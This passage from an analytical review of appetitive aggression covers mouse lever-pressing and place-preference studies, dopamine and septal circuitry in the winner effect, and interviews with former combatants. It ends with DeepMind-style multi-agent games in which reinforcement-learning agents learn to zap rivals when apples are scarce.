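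Withholding status during the test is just as hard. The experimenter can disconnect a food dispenser, but a rival that backs away has already given the attacker some of what it was fighting for. Moving the animal to a group where its old rank has no value wouldn't solve the problem, because habits tend to weaken in new surroundings. If the animal stopped fighting there, the experimenter could not tell whether the cause was the loss of rank's value or the absence of familiar cues.

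With people, an experimenter could use a game in which players attack each other to climb a ranking. After training, the experimenter would announce that nobody will see or record the final ranking, and would hide the results of all further attacks. Players might still care about their rank, so the experimenter would also need a test equivalent to offering the rat its food. For example, the experimenter could let players buy a higher place for a small sum, without attacking anyone. If they pay, they still value rank, and their continued attacks are not evidence of habit.

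## Mice that work for the chance to attack

In a devaluation test of trained attack, attacking is the action and food is the reward. To find out whether an animal wants to attack when it has no food to gain, researchers make the chance to fight a rival the reward for a harmless action, such as pressing a lever.

The idea that animals will work for the chance to attack is about sixty years old. *Rage against the machine* (Goodwin, 2024), a dissertation on aggression in mice, reports that Siamese fighting fish, homing pigeons and fighting cocks all learned to do this, though the fish's opponent was only a likeness of another fish. Mice crossed electric grids and navigated mazes to get at a weaker mouse.

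### Returning to the place where the fights happened

Researchers now commonly use conditioned place preference, a method first developed to measure how rewarding drugs are. A mouse meets an intruder in one compartment and spends time alone in another that looks or feels different. Later, the mouse can move freely between the two with no intruder in either. If it spends more time where it met the intruder, the encounters were probably rewarding.

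Most of this work uses male CD-1 mice, a strain that breeders keep genetically varied. Goodwin describes experiments in which adult males repeatedly met younger, submissive males of another strain. About 70% attacked and came to prefer the compartment where they had met the younger males, while the other 30% came to avoid it. The attackers' preference lasted for several weeks after the last encounter.

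The researchers then put a large group of non-attackers through ten more days of encounters. Half of them began to attack some of the time, and these mice also came to prefer the place where they had met the intruders. So a mouse that at first avoids such encounters can come to find them rewarding. Allport's functional autonomy requires this kind of change, but he was describing motives that grow out of earlier ones, and these mice had not been fighting for some other goal. Living alone may also have contributed to the change, because isolation makes male mice more aggressive.

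Walking into a compartment costs a mouse almost nothing, however, so a place preference can't tell us how much it wants to fight.

### Pressing a lever for an intruder

In aggression self-administration, a mouse must perform an action for the chance to attack another mouse. Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, used a version with twelve two-minute trials a day. In each trial, a light comes on in the chamber, and ten seconds later a lever slides out. If the male presses it, he hears a tone, a door opens and a young male of a more submissive strain comes in. Over the week, the 35 males in this part of the experiment pressed on more trials and pressed sooner. They had unlimited food in their home cages, so hunger does not explain the pressing.

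The mice had to learn to press, so a value-free habit of attacking can't explain why they pressed. According to Goodwin, only about 70% of mice learn to do so, even among males already selected for attacking.

The experimenters also set up the fights to favor the males, by choosing intruders that are younger, smaller or already used to losing. Goodwin notes that a male stops working for intruders if they start to win. The males therefore work for something closer to an easy victory than to a fight.

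### Relapse, choice and punishment

Pressing a lever for the chance to attack could still be ordinary behaviour rather than a sign of addiction, since mice also press levers for food. In *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice*, Golden, Heins and colleagues (2017) tested whether some mice seek fights the way an addict seeks drugs. They used tests from drug addiction research in three experiments with older CD-1 males, which could press a lever for access to younger males.

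In the first experiment, Golden and colleagues trained the mice to press the lever, then tested them for relapse after forced abstinence, a period without access to intruders. In a relapse test, the experimenter brings back the lever and the signals that went with it, withholds the reward and counts the presses. In the second experiment, the researchers used punishment to suppress the pressing before testing for relapse. The mice readily learned to press in both experiments and were prone to relapse.

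Relapse, like slow extinction, fits two explanations. A mouse that presses without reward may still expect an intruder, or it may be acting on a stored value that nothing has corrected since training.

For the third experiment, Golden and colleagues put a larger group of mice through several tests:

- a choice between an attack and another reward
- a relapse test
- a progressive ratio test, in which each reward costs more presses than the one before, until the mouse gives up
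- punishment for pressing

The researchers then used cluster analysis to sort the mice into groups with similar results. They called one group, about 19% of the mice, "addicted". These mice attacked intensely, were less likely to choose the other reward, worked harder for each attack, relapsed more and were less deterred by punishment.

It matters that the same mice stood out on several tests, because a mouse might do well on any one of them for an unrelated reason. A mouse that likes pressing levers, for example, would score high on the progressive ratio but have no reason to prefer attacks to another reward. The 19% figure deserves less weight, because cluster analysis can divide animals into groups even when they vary smoothly from mild to extreme. These studies also commonly screen out the 20–30% of males that don't attack. If the screening removes a quarter, 19% of those left is only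 about 14% of the original mice.

Golden and colleagues' results do not seem to support their suggestion that compulsive aggression has an evolutionary origin, because the experiments compared individuals of one laboratory strain and did not measure whether the trait had ever helped a mouse survive or breed.

### Why punishment is a different test from devaluation

Addiction researchers often treat reward seeking as compulsive when it continues despite punishment. This criterion differs from the devaluation test for habit, which makes the outcome worthless, because punishment adds an unpleasant consequence while leaving the outcome itself unchanged.

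Suppose that a chance to attack has a value of 5 to one mouse and 2 to another, and that the punishment for pressing subtracts 3 for each. If both mice plan, the first will press for a net gain of 2, and the second will stop because pressing would leave it with a net loss of 1. The mouse that keeps pressing is then entirely goal-directed and continues because it wants to attack more than the other does.

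A mouse with a strong habit of pressing might also keep pressing despite punishment, at least for a while, and so might one that feels less pain or is slow to connect the punishment with the lever. We therefore can't tell from resistance to punishment whether the "addicted" mice valued attacking highly or had stopped taking its value into account. Their other results suggest that they valued it highly, because a habit of pressing one lever would not lead a mouse to pass up another reward when it had a choice, unless it had also practised choosing.

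To find out whether the pressing is a habit, an experimenter would have to devalue the attack itself. Males stop pressing when intruders start to win, which comes close to such a test, but a model-free learner would also press less after its presses led to defeat. A better test would let stronger mice beat the male away from the lever, then return him to the chamber with the lever but no intruders. If he pressed less from the start, he would be using what he had learned about fighting elsewhere. The experimenter would also need a second lever that had earned food, to check whether he pressed less only because defeat had subdued him, as it may.

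Satiety might also devalue fighting. A male could fight one intruder after another until he lost interest, then have a short session with the lever and no intruders. This may well be harder than sating a rat with sugar pellets, since fighting can make a mouse more ready to fight, and he might not lose interest before the supply of intruders ran out.

### D1 cells in the accumbens

The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, the region where dopamine tracked reward in the mice that Greenstreet and colleagues studied. Some cells in the nucleus accumbens respond to dopamine through the D1 receptor and others through the D2 receptor. In *Nucleus Accumbens Drd1-Expressing Neurons Control Aggression Self-Administration and Aggression Seeking in Mice*, Golden, Jin and colleagues (2019) examined which of these cells take part when a mouse presses for a chance to attack.

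They looked for traces of recent activity in each type of cell and used chemogenetics, which gives selected cells an artificial receptor so that a drug can turn their activity up or down. The D1 cells were critical both for pressing for the chance to attack and for seeking that chance on the first day of abstinence. Inhibiting these cells reduced appetitive aggression, according to Goodwin's summary.

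The researchers changed the cells' activity and the behaviour changed with it, which is better evidence than a scan showing only that the accumbens is active during a fight. The result fits the view that an attack can act as a reward, since the accumbens is important for motivated behaviour in general. It doesn't show how attacking became rewarding, because the liking could depend on the same cells whether a mouse was born with it, got it from winning fights or learned it from some other reward.

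### Attacks that the mouse did not ask for

Goodwin and colleagues also asked whether an attack differs when the mouse has worked for it. They screened males for aggression and divided the attackers at random. The 35 described earlier pressed for intruders. Another 31 were in the same kind of chamber and received intruders about as often, whatever they did.

The two groups attacked on a similar share of trials, for a similar length of time, and bit the same parts of the body. Software that classifies movements from video detected differences in how the animals moved during attacks, and the intruders spent more time trying to escape from the males that had not pressed. In an earlier comparison in Goodwin's dissertation, which used another outbred strain, the males that did not press made more and longer attacks, so the similarity may depend on the strain.

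The researchers then counted recently active cells in 41 brain regions in the two groups of fighters and a third group that had stayed in their home cages, with eight or nine mice per group. Activity differed among the three groups in 25 regions, but in most of these the fighters differed from the mice at home and not from each other. According to the article's tables, the two groups of fighters differed significantly in only two regions. Chance could easily produce one or two differences among 41 regions, and the researchers did not correct for the number of regions they tested.

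They also report that activity rose and fell together across more of the brain in the mice that had pressed. The difference may be real, but correlations based on eight or nine animals are unstable. Levels of neuroligin-2, a protein that helps build inhibitory connections between cells, did not differ between the groups. Mice with less of it in the accumbens attacked more, whether or not they had pressed.

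Goodwin and colleagues call the first kind of aggression appetitive and the second reactive. These labels are questionable because the researchers assigned the mice at random. Most of the second group would presumably have learned to press if given the chance, and they may have found fighting just as rewarding. The experiment compares fights that a mouse controls with fights that it doesn't, which might explain why the differences are so small.

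### Do the mice just want company?

Pressing the lever only brings in another mouse. A male that lives alone might press it for company, then attack in reaction to a stranger in his space. In that case, neither behavior would come from a liking for aggression.

Male CD-1 mice will press for access to another mouse. In Lee, Venniro and colleagues' (2024) *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, pressing opened a door for a minute, exposing a wire mesh. Eight males had a familiar cagemate of the same age behind the mesh, while five others had only an empty chamber. The first group pressed far more, and kept pressing as the number of presses required rose from one to six. After 15 days alone, they also pressed more than the others in a test with no partner present. The mesh made fighting nearly impossible, so they were probably pressing for friendly contact.

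Relapse after abstinence looks like a sign of addiction when the reward is an attack, but it also occurs when the reward is a familiar companion. Choosing an intruder over food is ambiguous as well. Lee and colleagues note that female CD-1 mice, which were not fighting, also prefer social contact to tasty food.

The female mice in Goodwin's research had attacked intruders in their home cages, and they learned to press a lever for intruders about as well as males did. But they rarely attacked the intruder once it arrived. An experimenter who counted only lever presses would have concluded that these females were seeking fights.

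The males show hints of the same thing. In the 2026 experiment, they earned more intruders over the days, but the number of trials on which they attacked did not rise significantly. (The statistic given in the article's text for an increase in attack bouts is the one listed in its table for sniffing the intruder's face.) In the dissertation, the share of earned encounters that included an attack fell over the course of training. If attacking were the only reward, one would expect attacks to increase along with presses.

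The place preference experiments suggest that company isn't all that matters, because attackers and non-attackers met the same sort of intruder, but only the attackers came to like the place where they met it. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters didn't assign mice to attack or not, and the non-attackers may simply have been afraid of strangers.

Isolation also affects the desire for company and the readiness to attack differently, as one would expect if the two motives are separate. Lee and colleagues found that males that had lived alone for a month or more attacked their partners much more than group-housed males did. But in a separate experiment, males with a long history of isolation pressed for contact about as much as males from groups. The second comparison involved only 17 mice, and all of them lived alone once the social training began.

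Lee and colleagues see no conflict between their results and the studies of aggression, which mostly used older, often sexually experienced males and gave them smaller, younger strangers. That seems right, and it suggests a fairly simple experiment. Males could press one lever for a young stranger behind mesh and another for the same stranger without the mesh. Any extra pressing on the second lever would be for what the mesh prevents, which includes sniffing and mounting as well as biting, so the experimenter would have to check what the males did once they reached the stranger.

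The reward of company probably explains some of the pressing, but not all of it. The attackers' place preference and the cluster of traits in Golden's 19% are hard to explain unless some males find attacking a weaker mouse rewarding.

### These mice never fought for food

Even if every press were for the attack, the experiments would not support the argument that aggression starts as a means and becomes an end. To support it, they would have to use animals that first fought to get something else. The researchers instead selected males that already attacked intruders and made attack the reward, and attacking never brought these mice food.

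The former non-attackers come closest, because their attitude to the encounters did change. But it changed through repeated encounters with weak opponents, and an animal can presumably learn that winning is pleasant without ever needing to win.

The mice's experience before the experiment also complicates the interpretation. Goodwin and colleagues used retired breeding males more than four months old. These males had lived with females, and any that had driven off a rival may have learned to associate fighting with mating. Attacking would then be a conditioned reinforcer that still had some of its value, rather than a primary reward. Place preference lasts for several weeks, but that doesn't rule this out, because the test gives the mice little chance to learn that fights no longer lead to females.

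### Males, strains and living alone

Nearly all of these results come from male mice of outbred strains. Common inbred strains often need long isolation or repeated provocation before they fight much, which is one reason researchers use a C57BL/6J mouse as the victim. *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* describes almost the same lever task, run over 16 days, with SW mice instead of CD-1 mice. Because most males of these strains attack on sight, the results can't show how common it is for mice in general, or other mammals, to find fighting rewarding.

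The females that pressed but did not attack are not enough evidence that appetitive aggression is a male trait. Female Syrian hamsters fight readily, and the place preference method for mice drew partly on Meisel and Joppa's earlier research with them. Female mice also attack in other circumstances, such as when defending their pups, so a lever that brings an unfamiliar young mouse may be the wrong test for them.

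Housing could matter most. The fighters in the 2026 study lived alone throughout. In Lee and colleagues' study, no male attacked his partner at four weeks old, when the isolated males had been alone for only a few days. Group-housed males stayed peaceful as adults. Much of the aggression that males will work for in these experiments may therefore come from how laboratories house them.

### Former combatants

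Asking people whether they enjoyed a fight avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. The psychologists Thomas Elbert and Roland Weierstall and their colleagues interviewed former combatants from several conflicts, including those in Uganda, Rwanda and Colombia. They used a questionnaire called the Appetitive Aggression Scale, which includes questions about whether hurting an opponent was exciting and whether the person got carried away once a fight had started. Some former fighters answered yes to both.

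Combatants are in one respect a better test than the mice, because their violence often begins as a means to something else. Many people take up arms for pay, protection or a cause, or because someone forces them to. A man who joined for the wages and later looked forward to the fighting would be a fair example of what Allport meant.

A single interview years later can't show whether fighting led a man to enjoy violence, or whether men who already enjoyed it volunteered for more fighting and stayed longer. He may also find it hard to separate the excitement of violence from the respect of his comrades or the relief of surviving, although the definition of appetitive aggression depends on that distinction.

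He may also not be telling the truth. Some men will play down their enjoyment because they are ashamed of it or afraid of the courts, while others will boast. The researchers report that in some groups, fighters who found violence more appealing had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. This could be because attraction to violence protects people from trauma, or because men who want to seem tough say that they enjoyed the fighting and deny having nightmares about it.

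Golden and colleagues mention another kind of human evidence, the high rate at which people imprisoned for violence return to prison, and compare it with relapse among drug users. Reoffending rates don't depend on self-report, but they are even weaker evidence of motive. A released man may fight again because he owes money, because his old enemies have found him or because robbery is the only way he knows to make a living. To count his return as appetitive aggression, we would need to know that he sought out the fight and had nothing else to gain from it.

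## How repeated winning changes the brain's control of attack

The males that pressed levers for intruders were already willing to fight when the experiments began, perhaps partly because of earlier fights. An animal that has won a fight is more likely to attack again and to win, which biologists call the winner effect. In *The multi-stage plasticity in the aggression circuit underlying the winner effect*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024) trace this effect to a series of changes in the brain circuit that controls attack.

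Each time a rival flees the berry patch, the animal gets a win as well as a meal. If winning alone makes it more ready to attack, it could keep charging at rivals after it no longer wants the berries, even though it has stored nothing about their value.

### The winner effect

Good fighters tend to win, so a mouse that won yesterday will probably win today even if yesterday's fight left it unchanged. Experimenters can control for this by arranging who wins, for example by supplying a weak opponent, or by comparing the same mouse before and after a series of wins. They also need a new opponent each time, because the old one may have learned to give up.

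A genuine winner effect could still be sensible. Suppose half of all mice are strong and win 80% of their fights, the other half are weak and win 20%, and no mouse knows which kind it is. Given what it knows, a mouse has a 50% chance of winning its first fight. That chance rises to 68% after one win and 79% after three. If a fight is worth the risk only when the chance of winning is above 60%, a mouse that plans should leave its first rival alone but start fights once it has won one, because the win raises its estimate of its own strength while its aims stay the same.

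Becker and Marler prevented the winner effect in California mice by blocking dopamine receptors after the contest. Dai and Lin cite their work as evidence that the D1 receptor is involved. A drug given after a fight can't have changed how the mouse fought, so it probably interfered with what the mouse learned from winning. A winning mouse could learn that attacking is rewarding, or simply that it is stronger than its rivals.

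Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when another mouse attacks and defeats it, as would be expected if winning were rewarding. Willmore and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres in this area while mice were losing, and the mice became more likely to fight back. The effect was the same whether or not the stimulation coincided with the fighting. If the dopamine had been reinforcing particular acts, as in model-free learning, the timing should have mattered.

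### Dopamine in novices and experienced fighters

In January 2025, Bing Dai, Dayu Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on how fighting experience changes dopamine's role in attack. They studied the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. They called male mice with less than three days of fighting experience novices and those with more than eight days experts.

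The researchers used chemogenetics to raise or lower the activity of dopamine cells in this area. According to NYU Langone Health's press release on the study, *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs*, novice mice attacked for twice as long when the cells were more active and did not fight at all when the cells were blocked. Dai and Lin describe the effect of blocking more cautiously, as a marked suppression. Neither change affected how long expert mice attacked.

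The experts might not have responded to extra dopamine activity because they were already fighting about as much as a mouse can. That limit would not explain why they kept fighting when the cells were blocked, so the blocking result is more informative. The study's data are free to download, according to NYU's *Experience-Dependent Dopamine Modulation of Male Aggression*, so other researchers can check how close the experts were to the limit.

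In another experiment, Dai and colleagues disrupted the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that cells need to make dopamine, in the same part of the midbrain. Males that had never fought then met intruders repeatedly over eight days but never came to attack consistently, while control mice became more aggressive until their fighting levelled off at a high level. Experts remained as aggressive as before when the gene was disrupted.

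Early on, mice seem to need dopamine for fighting itself as well as for any learning, though they seem not to need it to fight once they have learned. The novices in the first experiment had already begun to attack, and blocking their dopamine cells suppressed the attacks.

The results also apply only to males. According to the press release, changing dopamine had no effect on aggression in females, while Dai and Lin report that activating the cells had a limited or negative effect on mothers' aggression.

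### How experience loosens a brake in the septum

Dai and colleagues attribute the change to the lateral septum, a region deep in the front of the brain that receives some of this dopamine. The cells in its upper part inhibit one another. In a mouse that has never fought, this inhibition is strong enough to block signals from the hippocampus that carry social information relevant to aggression.

When these signals get through, the upper part of the septum inhibits the lower part. The lower part normally restrains an area of the hypothalamus that promotes attack, so inhibiting the lower part releases that area. Dopamine helps the signals get through by acting on D2 receptors in the upper part, which weakens the inhibition among the cells there.

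Dai and colleagues found evidence in slices of brain tissue that repeated fighting weakens the inhibition even without dopamine. They also found that in living mice, intruders at first triggered a strong release of dopamine in the septum. The release was greatest on the day a mouse first attacked and shrank as the mouse gained experience. Expert fighters also had less messenger RNA for D2 receptors, though the researchers don't yet know how fighting causes that reduction.

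NYU Langone Health reports that when the team stopped dopamine release into the septum, novice males never learned to fight, but experienced males kept fighting. This result supports the proposed mechanism better than the tissue measurements alone, because it connects the septum to the same difference in behaviour.

Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Dopamine promotes aggression in mice via ventral tegmental area to lateral septum projections*, that dopamine in the septum can start fights without being rewarding. They used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in different parts of the brain. Stimulating those in the septum made males fight for longer and attack sooner, but stimulating those in the nucleus accumbens had no detectable effect on fighting.

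The researchers then let the mice choose between two areas and stimulated them in only one. Mice stimulated in the accumbens preferred that area, but mice stimulated in the septum did not. The extra dopamine in the septum therefore made the mice fight without being something they would seek out. The test doesn't show whether they enjoyed fighting, since it measured their response to the stimulation and involved no attacks.

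Both teams describe dopamine as removing a restraint on attack, but they disagree about some details. Mahadevia and colleagues think dopamine quiets septal cells that would otherwise restrain attack, whereas Dai and colleagues found that cells in the upper septum become more active when a mouse attacks. The two teams may have studied different kinds of cells.

### Stronger connections in the hypothalamus

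Winning also changes the area of the hypothalamus that the septum restrains. *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (2020) studied mice that won fights over several days and became more aggressive. It found that connections from nerve cells near the amygdala to cells in this area had undergone long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength.

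Strengthening the connection with light in living mice increased the effect of winning on aggression, and weakening it reduced the effect. The stronger connection therefore probably helps cause the increase in aggression.

About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive with training, although all the mice were inbred and nearly identical genetically. These mice had less testosterone than the others, and the connection did not strengthen in them. When the researchers gave them testosterone, both the connection and the behaviour began to change with experience. Two animals could therefore develop different tendencies to attack after winning the same fights for the same reward, for reasons that have little to do with how well either learns about rewards.

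These changes suggest that the animal may charge a rival at the berry patch because, after many wins, the sight of one triggers an attack more easily. This explanation involves neither a stored value nor a habit. If it is right, the animal should also have become quicker to attack rivals in places where it has never found berries.

### Haloperidol after two days and after twenty

Long before the *Nature* study, a Russian group had found that experience changes how mice respond to haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The group keeps two males in a cage with a clear, perforated partition that lets them see, hear and smell each other, and removes the partition for ten minutes each afternoon. *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice with Repeated Experience of Aggression* reports that both males tend to attack at first, but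 that one is clearly dominant within two or three meetings. The winner stays in its own cage and meets a series of losers.

In *Effects of haloperidol on communicative and aggressive behavior*, Kudryavtseva (1999) tested haloperidol at 0.1 and 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Novices took longer to attack and attacked for less time, both 30 minutes and 24 hours after the drug, and more so at the higher dose. Neither dose significantly affected any measure of aggression in males that had won 20 daily fights. McMillen and colleagues trained mice in eight sessions over two weeks and found that drugs that block D2 receptors reduced their aggression only at doses that also impaired their movement.

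Experiments with drugs and on particular cells both show that attack depends less on dopamine after practice. But dopamine may not be the only system involved. Smagin, Galyamina and colleagues (2022), in *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems*, report that naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, also stopped suppressing attack in males with 20 days of wins. Perhaps long experience makes attack harder to suppress with drugs in general.

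Other experiments suggest that experienced fighters still need dopamine, or at least respond to it. Serova and Naumenko gave nine dominant males a drug that blocks dopamine production throughout the brain. Eight attacked less and lost their dominant position, although they moved around as much as before. These males had won fights, but they had lived alone for only five days beforehand and may not have had much experience. The brain also makes noradrenaline from dopamine, so the drug may have had these effects by reducing noradrenaline instead.

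Haney, Miczek and colleagues found that a low dose of amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, made inexperienced mice more aggressive. After ten fights, even 0.1 milligrams per kilogram made mice less aggressive, without changing how much they moved. The experienced fighters had become more sensitive to the drug's calming effect. Because amphetamine acts on the whole brain, this result is compatible with the septum having lost its need for dopamine, but it rules out the broader claim that dopamine drugs have no effect on aggression in experienced fighters.

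### Two weeks without a fight

Once a mouse has won many fights, its aggression can survive a long break. In *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues (2025) let males win for 20 days and then left the partition in place for 14 days. Afterwards, the winners spent more time at the partition trying to reach the neighbour than they had before the break. When the experimenters removed the partition, they also showed more hostile behaviour. (This measure includes scattering sawdust at the loser and pinning it down to groom it, so it isn't just a count of attacks.)

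A cached value can explain why aggression lasts through a break, since nothing happens during the break to correct the value, but it can't explain why aggression would increase. A habit based purely on repetition can't explain the increase either, because the winner spends two weeks near a rival without attacking, which should leave the habit unchanged or weaken it.

Kudryavtseva and colleagues compare the increase to withdrawal in drug addicts. They suggest that repeated winning makes mice tolerant to their own opioids, and that the lack of fights then creates a drive to attack. If fighting is rewarding for these males, their desire for it might also build up during the break, as hunger does. *Modeling fighting deprivation effect in mouse repeated aggression paradigm* (2011) reports that access to females or sweet water during the break appeared to have only a minor effect on the increase,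 which suggests that it was not only due to a lack of other pleasures.

But a winner behind a partition can see and smell a rival that it used to attack every afternoon and can no longer reach. That may well be frustrating, and frustration can provoke attacks, as it did in the pigeons whose food stopped. Experimenters could test this by removing the neighbour for the two weeks. If the males still came back more aggressive, frustration at the partition could not be the reason. Experimenters could also let another group of winners keep fighting throughout, to see whether aggression would have kept rising without the break.

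### Has attacking become a habit?

The dopamine results look like habit formation. Attacks depend less on dopamine as a mouse gains practice, just as lever pressing can come to depend less on the value of the food. Model-free learning also explains the gene experiments. If dopamine carries the prediction errors that teach a mouse the value of attacking, a mouse that can't make dopamine will never learn that value, but a mouse that has already learned it can keep using it without dopamine.

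That explanation makes a prediction that the experiments did not test. A mouse that needs dopamine to learn a value also needs it to correct one. Experimenters could disrupt dopamine production in experts and then make them lose to stronger opponents. If the experts were acting on a cached value, they should be slower to give up attacking than experts with normal dopamine. (They might still give up at a normal rate if they learned from the pain of defeat in some other way.)

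The main objection to the habit interpretation is that no one tested whether the mice would still attack after the outcome was devalued. Insensitivity to haloperidol does not show that a mouse is insensitive to what an attack brings, because a mouse that attacks because it expects and wants to win could pass or fail the haloperidol test for reasons unrelated to that goal.

There is some evidence that many winners respond to the result of a fight. Smagin and colleagues observed that most of the aggressive males usually stopped attacking once the loser was completely submissive or still. The most aggressive males paused briefly and attacked again, whatever the loser did. Those that stopped seem to have done so because they had got what they were fighting for, although a motionless mouse may simply be a weaker trigger for attack. The most aggressive males are better candidates for habit, but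 they might equally have kept attacking because they enjoyed it.

The location of the changes is also evidence against habit, though weaker. Lesion studies in rats connect habits with the dorsolateral striatum, whereas Dai and colleagues found the changes in the septum. Mahadevia and colleagues also saw no effect on aggression when they stimulated dopamine fibres in the dorsal striatum. However, Smagin and colleagues report signs of greater dopamine activity in the dorsal striatum of winners, and changes in the activity of several genes there. The gene evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from six samples per brain region and many of the differences only just reached statistical significance. It is still too early to rule out that repeated winning changes the habit circuits.

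Psychologists define habits by how an animal behaves, so a change in the hypothalamus could in principle produce one. A stronger connection between cells that respond to a rival and cells that drive attack is close to the older idea of a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response.

Lin prefers to describe the change as maturation, saying in the press release that aggression is innate but needs dopamine and fighting experience to mature in adulthood. The mouse is born with the circuit for attack, and its first fights remove a restraint on that circuit. Age alone can't explain the change, because the control mice and the mice without dopamine were tested over the same eight days, and only the controls became reliably aggressive.

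A habit should be tied to the situation in which the animal learned it, while a circuit that has lost its restraint should produce attacks in many situations. Smagin and colleagues describe males with long winning histories as attacking any other mouse in any situation, which fits maturation better. This doesn't rule out a cached value that has spread from one rival to all of them. Because the winners fought in their own cages, a useful test would be to put an experienced winner in an unfamiliar cage with an unfamiliar rival. If it attacked as quickly as at home, and haloperidol still made no difference, habit would be a poor explanation.

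### Antipsychotic drugs in people

Doctors often use antipsychotic drugs to control violent behaviour in psychiatric patients. If people resemble these mice, the drugs should work best on those who have only recently become aggressive. Dai and Lin point to a large study of autistic children with severe behavioural problems, in which nearly 70% responded well to risperidone, an antipsychotic that blocks D2 receptors. Two thirds of those who responded, or just under half of all the children, still benefited after six months. The drugs seem to work less well in adults with long histories of aggression, and their effect in these patients may come largely from sedation.

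This comparison is a weak test of the idea. Dai and Lin suggest that the children can be considered novice aggressors, but a child with behavioural problems severe enough to need medication may have been hitting people for years. The children and adults also differ in age and diagnosis, and risperidone acts on serotonin as well as dopamine receptors. Lin says more research is needed to conclude that past behaviour affects how well these drugs work in people.

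A better study would compare patients of about the same age and with the same diagnosis, but with different histories of violence, and randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo. It would also need to measure sedation. Even if the drug worked less well in patients with long histories of violence, doctors would not know whether those patients were violent from habit, because they enjoyed it, or because it still got them what they wanted.

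## How attacking a rival emerges in resource games

In a computer simulation, researchers choose what a learner is rewarded for, whereas with a mouse they have to infer what it gets out of fighting. They can reward the learner for collecting food, give it nothing for attacking, and see whether it attacks anyway. Two studies from the AI company DeepMind did this in 2017, and later researchers have reused their games and their way of measuring aggression.

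### Two agents and some apples

In Gathering, a game Leibo and colleagues designed, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a rival that the beam hits twice drops out of the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

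Each agent learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes a picture of the agent's surroundings and estimates the value of each of its eight actions. The agent uses the Q-learning update described earlier, with γ = 0.99, and treats the other agent as part of the environment.

The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival from play. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired their beams while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or hits removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When firing rates changed later, they almost always rose. Each environment's settings stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tested how attacks arise, but not whether they would stop if apples became plentiful.

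An invented example shows why both settings matter. Suppose each agent collects 0.1 apples per step while both are playing, and 0.2 when it has the apples to itself. Aiming and firing takes 5 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and the rival is then gone for 25. The attacker therefore gives up 0.5 apples and gains an extra 2.5. If the rival is gone for only 5 steps, the attacker breaks even. If apples grow back so fast that each agent is already collecting as many as it can, removing the rival adds nothing, and the attacker loses the apples it could have collected while aiming and firing.

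### Discounting, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied how much weight the agents gave to future rewards. Agents that gave them more weight attacked more, probably because firing brings nothing at the time and the extra apples come later. In the invented example, the attack has a discounted net value of about 1.6 apples with γ = 0.99 but only 0.14 with γ = 0.9, and it is a loss with γ = 0.8. If aggression in this game came from poor impulse control, we would expect the more patient agents to attack less. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack.

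The agents train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Agents with a buffer of a million steps attacked less than agents with the usual 100,000. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra experience of the rival that a larger buffer provides, which they say improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. That is plausible, but a larger buffer also keeps older experience in use for longer, which could itself slow the learning of attacks.

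Agents with larger networks attacked their rivals more in the apple-picking game. They also cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network seems to help agents learn whichever behavior is harder, rather than making them more aggressive in general.

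Leibo and colleagues describe this class of learning algorithm as the leading candidate theory of how animals learn habits, so they take their model to cover only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", without conscious deliberation. In this report's terms, their agents act on cached values. Whether the firing is a habit depends on which account of habit one accepts, since Miller and colleagues would class any choice based on expected reward as goal-directed.

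### How scarcity taught a group to attack

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger game in which the agents can destroy their own food supply. An apple grows back only if others remain nearby. With more than four apples within two squares, an apple has a 10% chance of regrowing at each step. With one or two, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit carries no reward or penalty, though the attacker loses time it could have spent eating.

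The group went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents started by acting at random, got better at finding apples, and learned not to fire because firing brought them nothing.

Between about episodes 900 and 1,500, the agents were so good at harvesting that they stripped the map too quickly for apples to grow back. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

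When apples were scarce, agents discovered that hitting a rival with the beam left the last few apples for them, and fighting broke out. Over the following episodes, they gradually began firing when apples were less scarce too. The harvest nevertheless recovered and ended slightly above its original level, because agents hit by the beam were temporarily out of the game and couldn't eat. For example, if each of twelve agents were hit after 75 steps in play, three would be out at any time, leaving nine to harvest. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

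The agents were peaceful early on because they had not yet found a use for the weapon, not because they were restraining themselves. Each was rewarded only for its own apples, so the recovery was a side effect of their later firing, not an attempt to conserve apples for the group.

Q-learning would spread firing to times when apples are more plentiful, because it moves value back from the moment of scarcity to the moments before it. A rival that eats freely now helps to empty the patch later, so removing it while there are still apples left can leave more for the agent. The spread can therefore occur while the attack still serves its purpose, even though it looks a little like an attack that no longer does.

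### Defending a territory

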